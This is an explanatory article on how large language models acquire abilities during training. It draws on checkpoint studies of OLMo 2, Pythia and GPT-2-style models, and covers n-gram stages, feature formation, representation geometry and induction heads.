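# What large language models learn at each stage of training

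## Training stages, checkpoints and measures of learning

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start random. Training changes the weights in small steps, often more than a million, and the program comes to handle grammar, recall capital cities, do school arithmetic and answer questions politely. These abilities appear at different points, and some later fade. To find out when each ability appears or fades, researchers run the same test on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training.

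### Next-token prediction

The unit of text is the token, a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. The average penalty over $N$ tokens is the loss:

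$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Loss calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.4 nats.

An update works on one batch of text. The training program computes the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights the other way:

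$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most real runs use Adam, a variant that rescales the step separately for each weight. Batch size is the amount of text used for each update. Larger batches give a steadier estimate of the gradient but fewer updates for the same amount of text.

### The stages in one model

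OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the data, the code and many checkpoints along with the finished model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made it.

Pretraining covered 4 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Each update used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so there were roughly 1.9 million updates. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 updates, then declined along a cosine curve that would have reached a tenth of the peak at 5 trillion tokens. Ai2 ended the schedule early, at 4 trillion, when the rate was a little under a fifth of the peak by the standard cosine formula.

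Mid-training kept the same objective but changed the training text. It lasted 50 billion tokens. About half of these came from filtered web pages and a fifth from mathematics, while academic papers, encyclopedia pages and question-and-answer material made up most of the rest. The learning rate fell linearly to zero. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran this stage and reported its length as 23,852 updates in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*.

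Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but it now trains on prompts with good answers. Ai2 next used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Ai2 ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first on mathematics and instruction-following and the second on mathematics alone.

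Walsh and colleagues report scores on two benchmarks over the course of training. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

| Point in training | What the stage added | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.3 | 26.9 |
| End of mid-training | 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics | 43.8 | 44.3 |
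| After supervised fine-tuning | 866,138 prompts with answers | 52.1 | 36.4 |
| After preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 59.0 | 39.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers | 68.3 | 40.0 |

Ai2 tested the first two models on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, and the last three with no examples but with written-out reasoning, so it would be a mistake to read the drop in the MMLU column as forgetting. The GSM8K column is closer to a fair comparison because every model got eight worked examples, though the last three got them in chat format.

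The score rose from 3.3 to 43.8 during mid-training, which used little more than 1% of the training text. Part of this gain is familiarity with the type of question rather than newly learned arithmetic, because the mid-training mix included GSM8K's own practice problems and thousands of copies with the numbers changed. The falling learning rate also affects scores. When Walsh and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model 50 billion more tokens of its ordinary pretraining text while the rate fell to zero, its average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0, but its score on a sample of GSM8K questions slipped from 28.5 to 27.0. The falling rate seems to account for some of the general improvement but not for the gain in mathematics, which needed mathematical text.

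The same complication affects any comparison between checkpoints. In another trial, runs with higher peak learning rates had a worse loss after 300 billion tokens, but nearly all of the difference disappeared once the rate had fallen to zero. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can therefore understate the run's progress because the learning rate is still high.

### Inside a transformer

Like nearly all current language models, OLMo 2 1B is a transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers. The vectors pass through 16 layers, and each layer adds something to them instead of replacing them. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, a layer computes

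$$h = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward part. After the last layer, one final matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. OLMo 2 1B has 16 in each layer. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the heads and the feed-forward part all add their output to the same stream, a researcher can multiply a single head's output by the final matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely.

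### Ways to date learning

Loss is the obvious measure to track because every training run records it anyway, but it averages over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and the model goes from giving that token a 1% chance to giving it 90%. The skill is now reliable, but the average loss has dropped by only 0.00045 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the usual way of monitoring training and adds that large benchmarks are not much better. A stalled GSM8K score might reflect weak arithmetic, poor planning or trouble with the English.

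The log-probability of a chosen answer is a finer measure than accuracy. The researcher fixes a prompt and its correct continuation, then records the log-probability each checkpoint assigns to that continuation. This shows progress long before the model would produce the answer itself. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a token can climb from last place to second in a vocabulary of 50,257 without changing accuracy.

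Log-probability also responds to changes that researchers did not intend to measure. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into their re-run of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training and compared the result with Ai2's original run. The log-probability of research papers they had not inserted still rose by 0.042 nats per token, apparently because they had inserted other papers from the same source. Inserting a paper raised its log-probability by a further 0.023 nats per token. Without the uninserted papers for comparison, one would have mistaken a general shift toward academic prose for memory of a document.

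Accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right, is easier to interpret, and the researcher picks a pass mark. Liu, Sun and colleagues define a task's emergence point either as the first checkpoint above a fixed accuracy or as the first to reach a given fraction of the model's own best score. The two definitions can give very different results. A model that never exceeds 30% accuracy may have an early emergence point under the second definition and none under the first. A pass mark can also make steady improvement look abrupt.

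Accuracy also depends on the question format, especially for small models. OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9 on MMLU after pretraining, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. Yet in a side experiment on vocabularies, Walsh and colleagues trained models of the same size on just 100 billion tokens and recorded scores of about 35. That experiment compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, while the other test used lettered options. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that OLMo 2 1B had learned some of the material and could not yet answer in the lettered format.

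Researchers can also measure a model's internals instead of its answers. Aoyama and colleagues feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and record how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time, as a copying head should. They also measure how much each head directly raises the score of the correct token, excluding any effect through later layers. In their example run, these measures rose slightly before accuracy did.

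Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, take the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that passes a test and impose them on the checkpoint just before it. If this intervention makes the earlier checkpoint do much better, the missing patterns were a large part of why it failed the test. Internal measures can still miss a mechanism that nobody thought to look for, or one spread thinly over many attention heads.

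None of this identifies the text that caused the change. To establish cause, researchers insert known text into the training data and measure its effect. Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The control was Ai2's original run, which used the same data in the same order everywhere else. This method gives about the cleanest evidence available on training, but it can date only what the model learns from the inserted text, and it is expensive because researchers have to run the training again.

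### Memorising a sentence and knowing a fact

A model has memorised the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" if it gives that exact wording an unusually high probability or completes the sentence from its opening. It has learned the fact if it can use that fact in other settings, such as naming the city where Australia's parliament sits or rejecting Sydney as the capital. A model may reproduce a sentence but fail every question about it. It may also answer the questions after training on the fact in a thousand wordings, without being able to reproduce any of them.

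The measures above differ in whether they test memory for text or knowledge. Banaei and colleagues score the likelihood of the documents themselves, which tests memory for text. Liu, Sun and colleagues include a task in which the model must name a country's capital, which comes closer to testing knowledge, though a model may fail only because it has not recognized the task. Memory for text and knowledge are especially hard to distinguish for well-known facts, because almost any rewording of a question about Canberra probably occurs somewhere in 4 trillion tokens. This is one reason some experimenters prefer invented facts.

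Memorisation and factual knowledge may develop on different schedules. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) studied a family of open models and found that a passage's position in the training order did not affect whether the model memorised it. Memorised passages were spread randomly through the run at a steady average rate. By contrast, accuracy on a task became linked to how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text only after 65,000 updates, 45% of the way through, and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. A correlation with term frequency is an indirect sign of factual knowledge, so this does not settle much, but it is a reason not to treat memorisation and factual knowledge as interchangeable measures.

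### Open checkpoints and their spacing

The Pythia models, from the open research group EleutherAI, remain the standard material for studying early training. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. Every run has 154 checkpoints: one at the random start, ten at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 updates until the end. An update covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to deal with ambiguous words, notes that there are nine more runs with other random seeds. Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights, which lets them distinguish consistent patterns from effects of particular starting weights.

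A series of checkpoints shows only the interval in which a model learned something. Baherwani and colleagues date the change to the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that passes. Over most of a Pythia run, that date can be wrong by up to 500 updates, or a billion tokens. This hardly matters late in training, but in the first few billion tokens the whole change can happen within that margin of error.

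For the first generation of OLMo, Ai2 released a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and Aoyama and colleagues calculate that the first one after the start comes at 4 billion tokens. Published estimates of when copying heads form range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens, so the heads have probably formed by then. Ai2 later repeated the early training of OLMo 2 1B from the same starting weights, in a run called *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with a checkpoint every 1,000 updates (2.1 billion tokens) for the first 37,000 updates. This run doesn't exactly reproduce the original, because large training runs are not fully deterministic, and the two runs share only four checkpoints, at 0, 21, 42 and 63 billion tokens.

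Checkpoints cover the end of training better. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* comes with checkpoints from every 20 updates of reinforcement learning. Another advantage of the 1B model is that its weights after mid-training come from a single run, as Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* documents. For the larger OLMo 2 models, Ai2 averaged the weights of several runs, so no single run produced the finished base model.

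LLM360, a project with members at Petuum and the university MBZUAI, also aimed to open up the whole of training. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) released Amber, with 360 checkpoints over 1.26 trillion tokens (about one every 3.5 billion), and CrystalCoder, with 143 checkpoints over 1.4 trillion tokens. They ran four benchmarks on every Amber checkpoint. Scores on two rose throughout, the MMLU score fell and then rose, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, seemed to decline as training went on. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the dip in MMLU. The project later added a much larger model, with 65 billion weights, described in *LLM360 K2* (2025).

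Wide spacing between checkpoints also hides forgetting. Banaei and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and the next checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after a document was inserted. Any effect that spiked and faded within that time looked smaller at the checkpoint or didn't appear at all, so their measured peaks are too low.

Much less is public about the leading commercial models. In a December 2023 survey, Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that even developers who released their final weights had largely stopped releasing intermediate ones. LLaMA, Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen and Yi were all released without them, and GPT-4 and Claude were fully proprietary. Outsiders can test a closed developer's finished model, but they cannot tell when during training it learned something unless the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints.

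The evidence on timing therefore comes from open and mostly small models. Baherwani and colleagues studied models with 14 to 410 million weights, and Liu, Sun and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion. Walsh and colleagues describe their finished OLMo 2 models as competitive with some proprietary ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Applying the timing or order of learning found in these open models to much larger systems, with different data and longer post-training, is an extrapolation that few people outside the companies that build them can check.

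## From word frequencies to context in early pretraining

Models first learn which words are common. They then learn which words tend to follow one another, in longer and longer sequences, and after that they begin to use the whole preceding text well. The first steps happen within the first few per cent of pretraining.

### Unigrams, bigrams and longer n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words: a unigram is one word, a bigram is two. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous $n-1$ words by looking up how often each continuation occurred in some body of text:

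$$p(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

Models that use different amounts of context would complete the sentence "She folded the letter and put it back in the" differently. A unigram model uses none of the context, so it predicts the most common word in English, "the", which makes no sense after another "the". A bigram model uses only the last word and would favour something like "first" or "same". A four-gram model uses "back in the" and would probably predict "day". Someone who has read the whole sentence expects "envelope" or "drawer".

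A transformer contains no such table of counts, but its predictions can resemble those of an n-gram model. To measure the resemblance, researchers compute the log-probability that the checkpoint and the n-gram model each give to many words in real text, then correlate the two lists. If a sequence never occurs in the training text, they use the counts for a shorter sequence.

### Learning curves for a million tokens

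Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained the same GPT-2-style model, with 124 million weights, five times. Each run had its own random seed and data order and lasted a million updates of 32,768 tokens, or about 33 billion tokens, which is six to seven passes over the same web text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 updates apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. At each checkpoint, they recorded the surprisal of each of a million tokens in text the model had not trained on. Surprisal is the loss on a single token, in bits (base-2 logarithms) instead of nats.

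They also generated text from the checkpoints. After 100 updates (3.3 million tokens), 99.8% of the output was "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 updates, 86.5% of the completions contained "of the first", and 71.1% contained it at least twice. By 10,000 updates, the models generally produced coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

The surprisals show the same progression. The models' predictions were closest to those of a unigram model around update 1,000. Their similarity to bigram, trigram, four-gram and five-gram models then peaked in that order. The stages overlap, since the models were already writing stock phrases when their overall predictions best matched word frequencies.

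All five runs went through this in nearly the same way. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, and the similarity included sudden rises and falls. Because each run shuffled the text differently, Chang and colleagues argue that these jumps must depend on what the model has already learned, not on the particular text in a batch, so some things can be learned only after others. A shared order doesn't prove this for every skill, however. Evanson and colleagues (2023) found that models acquire grammatical abilities in a similar order even though most of these abilities improve in parallel from the start.

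Common phrases were also less prone to forgetting. Word frequency accounted for 8% of the variation in how much a token's surprisal rose again during training, and the token's five-gram probability accounted for another 15%. Some of this forgetting is harmless, because a model that improves its predictions overall will take probability away from a few words that happen to be correct.

The study also shows how dates based on a model's own best score can mislead. It defines a token's age of acquisition as the point where surprisal has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Of the 122 tokens with both very early dates and very low five-gram probabilities, 96% had early dates only because the model never learned them well and improved on chance by at most 5%.

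### The same stages in other designs

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for these stages in models other than transformers. They compared Pythia and GPT-2 models with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads to look back at earlier tokens. They trained 18 small models themselves, six each of transformer, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. Altogether they tested 1,418 combinations of model, random seed and checkpoint, using models with 14 million to 12 billion weights.

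Their test words came from web sentences that were absent from the training data. For each word they computed the unigram log-probability $U$, the five-gram log-probability $G$, and a similarity score $S$, which is high when the word is close in meaning to the words before it, as "envelope" is to "letter". They then fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint:

$$\ln p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 U(w) + \beta_2 G(w) + \beta_3 S(w)$$

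All the variables are on the same scale, so the size of each $\beta$ shows how closely the model's predictions follow that variable when the other two are held fixed.

In every model, the unigram coefficient $\beta_1$ first rises steeply from about zero, along with the similarity coefficient, while the five-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. Next the unigram coefficient falls and the five-gram coefficient climbs. Finally all three level off. From update 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlate at 0.93 or higher, even between different designs.

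The three quantities together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, but that peak came early in training, when the models were still rather poor. The fit was best when the models were closest to plain word frequencies, and it fell as they improved. After the first few dozen updates (slightly later in the two smallest models), it never dropped below 50%, even at 12 billion weights. Some correlation is unavoidable, because any competent predictor has to give common words and familiar phrases high probability, so this result doesn't mean that half of what a large model does is n-gram lookup.

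The better evidence for stages is that the match with short n-grams gets worse while the match with longer ones gets better. Larger models also moved further from word frequencies than smaller ones, perhaps because small models lack the capacity to learn much else. But even late in training, every model still gave common words more probability than the five-gram counts warranted.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system trained on next-token prediction may have to pass through these stages. Results from three architectures support this idea fairly well, but the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million weights and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and all the test words were English.

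### Why common patterns come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to pick up simple regularities in their data before complicated ones. For language, much of the explanation probably lies in how often each pattern contributes to an update. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, worked this out for a much simplified model. Each token $i$ has a row of weights $w_i$ in the output matrix, and the model turns each text $s_j$ into a vector $f(s_j)$. One update changes the row by

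$$\Delta w_i = \eta \sum_j \big(\delta_{ij} - p_i(s_j)\big)\, f(s_j)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i(s_j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if that token really came next and 0 otherwise. Each time the token comes next, its row moves towards the vector for that text. Everywhere else the row moves away, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave it.

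A batch of 32,768 tokens probably contains "the" more than a thousand times and most five-word phrases not at all, so training pushes the model towards common words strongly and about equally in every batch, but towards "back in the day" only weakly and irregularly. In the simplified model, the rows for frequent tokens also separated from the others first. The derivation treats the network as linear and assumes that learning from one text doesn't affect predictions for another. It compares common and rare tokens rather than short and long contexts, so it supports the first n-gram stage more directly than the later ones.

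### Syntactic attention and grammar

The classic experiment on how grammar develops used BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tracked how much individual attention heads focused on words with a direct grammatical link, such as "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are missing". This pattern, called syntactic attention structure, formed abruptly, at the same time as a steep drop in the loss. Scores on grammar tests rose afterwards.

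The order alone doesn't show that the attention pattern caused the improvement in grammar, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. Models trained under this penalty failed to develop normal grammatical ability, which suggests that the pattern is necessary for it. When the researchers applied the penalty only briefly and then removed it, the models ended up better than ordinary ones. They think syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies, and that simplicity bias can harm a model by making it settle on syntactic attention too soon and neglect the others.

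BERT's timetable doesn't apply to models that predict the next token. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained such models, with 254 million weights, on about 100 billion tokens and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Accuracy reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then hardly changed. Chang and colleagues found the closest match to word frequencies far earlier, at 33 million tokens.

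### Features inside the model

A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to some recognisable pattern in the text, such as a plural noun. The difficulty in following one through training is that its direction changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by training a crosscoder, a separate small network that rebuilds the vectors of many checkpoints from a single shared list of features:

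$$\hat a^{(t)}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{(t)} + b^{(t)}$$

Here $\hat a^{(t)}(x)$ is the rebuilt vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, and $b^{(t)}$ is a constant. The activation $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present and is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own direction $d_i^{(t)}$. Training penalises the crosscoder for using many features at once, so if a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, its direction vector there shrinks to almost zero. The length of $d_i^{(t)}$ therefore measures how developed the feature is. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the features at each checkpoint, and the classifiers made fewer errors where the directions were longer (an average correlation of −0.87).

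They applied this to 32 checkpoints from a middle layer of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The features' directions also turned sharply at that point, by nearly 90 degrees. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between updates 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences and wider context came later, mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. In a broader test, more complex features also tended to peak later, but the relationship was weaker. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the features reached peak strength, which accounts for about a tenth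 of the variation in timing.

The clearest link to grammar comes from sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". In Pythia 160M, features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The features that mattered most changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, while keeping only those few dozen preserved it.

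*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, compares Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens in a similar way. Features tied to single tokens gave way to features for whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had stopped rising, so a model can still be changing how it handles grammar when its score on a grammar test is flat.

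Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature phase. To test for the first, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, between the model's unigram and bigram distributions and those of real text. Both divergences became low early in training, while the loss approached the lowest possible using only unigram or bigram statistics. They conclude that the model learns almost nothing except these two distributions early in training, and that features form once learning the distributions better would barely reduce the loss.

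### The geometry of representations

Another approach is to measure how many directions the model uses, without identifying what any of them represents. Li and colleagues ran thousands of text passages through OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints and collected the last-layer vector at the end of each passage. They then found the main directions along which these vectors vary and the share $p_i$ of the total variation along each. From these shares they calculated an effective number of directions, called RankMe:

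$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, RankMe is 100. If there are only two directions and one has 90% of the variation, RankMe is about 1.4.

The loss falls more or less steadily throughout pretraining, but RankMe falls, rises and then falls again. In what Li and colleagues call the warm-up phase, while the learning rate is still rising, RankMe collapses and the models write repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt. RankMe then grows two- to threefold in the entropy-seeking phase, and declines in the compression-seeking phase as the variation concentrates in fewer directions. Cheng and colleagues found the same rise and fall in models with a different architecture and different training text.

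To connect the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a model that looks up the longest matching sequence in the training data. That sequence was four tokens or shorter 72% of the time. Agreement between the two models increased during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly after that peak, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose throughout both phases.

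One test by Li and colleagues casts doubt on whether compression produces the later abilities. Removing the ten directions with the most variation left Pythia 1B's SciQ accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.9% compared with 83.8% before. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, no better than guessing. The information needed to answer SciQ questions was therefore mostly outside the directions in which variation was concentrating. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they also saw further rounds of expansion and compression late in OLMo 2 7B's training.

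Li and colleagues' simplified model reproduces all three phases when some tokens are much more frequent than others and the vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Both conditions hold for real language models. Removing either one from the simplified model made the compression phase disappear.

### The output layer learns too

A model may represent something internally before it can express it. The score for token $v$ is the product of the last-layer vector $h$ and that token's row $w_v$ in the output matrix, and training changes both. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the same two quantities at a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

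$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

The term responsible can't be identified from the output alone. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated the terms with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information directly from $h$.

They gave Pythia 6.9B sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural verbs. By update 512, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose the verb at chance. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove the model was ready to get the grammar right. A second test avoids this problem. He and colleagues scored Pythia 1B's vectors from update 256 with the output matrix from update 1,000, which lowered the loss on Wikipedia text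 by 1.50 nats. The early vectors already contained useful information that the early output matrix didn't convert into good predictions.

To find out when the output matrix develops, researchers fitted a crosscoder to its weights. In three Pythia models, the matrix changed most between updates 512 and 1,600. In Pythia 160M, simple classifiers could recognise 35 broad categories of word, such as animals, from the rows of the matrix by update 1,000.

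They then trained three models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. Each fourfold increase in its learning rate halved the number of updates before its features typically peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and closed the gap between probe and output sooner. After 270 million tokens, the fastest version had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the middle one, but by the end of training all three losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. The models were small and each setting was run only once, so the size of the effect may not hold for other models. Still, the experiment shows that some early differences between models reflect how fast the output layer learns and soon disappear.

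### How well the dates agree

| Study | Model | Change | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-2 style, 124 million weights | Closest match to word frequencies | About 1,000 | 33 million |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia 160M and 6.9B | Most features begin to form | About 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| He and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B | Output matrix changes most | 512 to 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 billion |
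| Li and colleagues | Pythia | Warm-up phase ends | About 1,430 | 3 billion |
| He and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Output matrix changes most | 9,000 to 28,000 | About 40 to 120 billion |

The Pythia dates fall close together, but they are not independent because they come from the same training runs, which have no checkpoints between updates 512 and 1,000. The learning rate also stops rising at update 1,430, which defines the end of the warm-up phase. This schedule could have produced several of the changes at once. He and colleagues tested this for the output matrix by halving the length of the learning-rate rise in one of their small models, and the matrix's features peaked at the same checkpoint as before. Nobody has run the same test on the middle-layer features or on RankMe.

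The timings don't agree outside Pythia. The GPT-2-style models were closest to word frequencies after 33 million tokens, which Pythia processes in only 16 updates. Counting updates instead of tokens doesn't make the timings match. Michaelov and colleagues found that models with about half a million tokens per update generally entered each stage after fewer updates than Pythia, which uses 2 million. Larger Pythia models went through the stages sooner than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. In OLMo 2 7B, the output matrix changed most at 1 to 3% of the first training stage, compared with 0.4 to 1.1% for Pythia, though the OLMo peak didn't stand out clearly from chance. The order of the stages is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of when they occur.

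The studies also describe the same stretch of training in different terms. Ge and colleagues describe the statistical phase in Pythia as largely over by update 1,000, whereas Li and colleagues find that n-gram memorisation is still increasing after the learning rate has stopped rising. These results are compatible because the first concerns single words and pairs, and the second mostly sequences of three or more tokens. The evidence on subject number is harder to reconcile with a purely statistical phase. Pythia 6.9B's vectors distinguished singular from plural subjects by update 512, before most of the middle-layer features had begun to form, so the model was already learning more than word frequencies and common pairs.

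## When models learn to copy from context

If a story introduces a character called Marta Quillon, a name that never appeared in the training text, a model can't use word statistics from training to predict "Quillon" after "Marta". "Quillon" is unlikely the first time but likely from then on, because the pair has already appeared in the story. Transformers learn to use this kind of evidence early in pretraining, and fairly abruptly, when they form attention heads called induction heads.

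### How an induction head works

Write the text as A B … A, where A is "Marta" and B is "Quillon", and treat each name as one token. Predicting B after the second A takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The vector at B now includes the information that A came before it.
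2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with the records at all earlier positions. The match is at B, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The head copies B into the vector at the current position, which raises B's score in the output.

The later head needs the earlier head's output, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer can't do this. The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens.

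*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how these heads develop during training. It defines an induction head by its behaviour, because working out its mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers. The mechanism can also vary. In GPT-2, the researchers had seen signs of a different mechanism with the same result, in which the earlier head finds the previous A and passes its position to the later head, which moves one place forward from it.

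The usual test is the repeated-sequence measure described earlier, called the prefix-matching score. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, usually with $n = 50$, each head's score is

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(x_i,\, x_{i-n+1})$$

where $\alpha(x_i, x_j)$ is the attention that the head gives to position $j$ when the model is at position $i$. The current token first appeared at position $i-n$, so $x_{i-n+1}$ is the token that followed it. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. Attention alone doesn't prove copying, so Olsson and colleagues also required the head's output to raise the score of the token it attends to.

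### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. The gap began below 0.15 nats, then rose to about 0.4 nats within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training (1 to 3 billion in their smaller models), and stayed there. During the same window, induction heads formed and a bump appeared in the loss curve. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

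The changes in how well the models predict individual tokens look like copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley".

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector, called a key, from each earlier position. They mixed each key with the one before it:

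$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $a$ for each head, and $\sigma(a)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains information about A without needing an earlier layer. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and appeared sooner in two-layer ones, as expected if induction heads are responsible.

The most direct evidence came from removing heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had also worked out from the weights how such a model copies, and they found no other mechanism that might explain its improvement at in-context learning.

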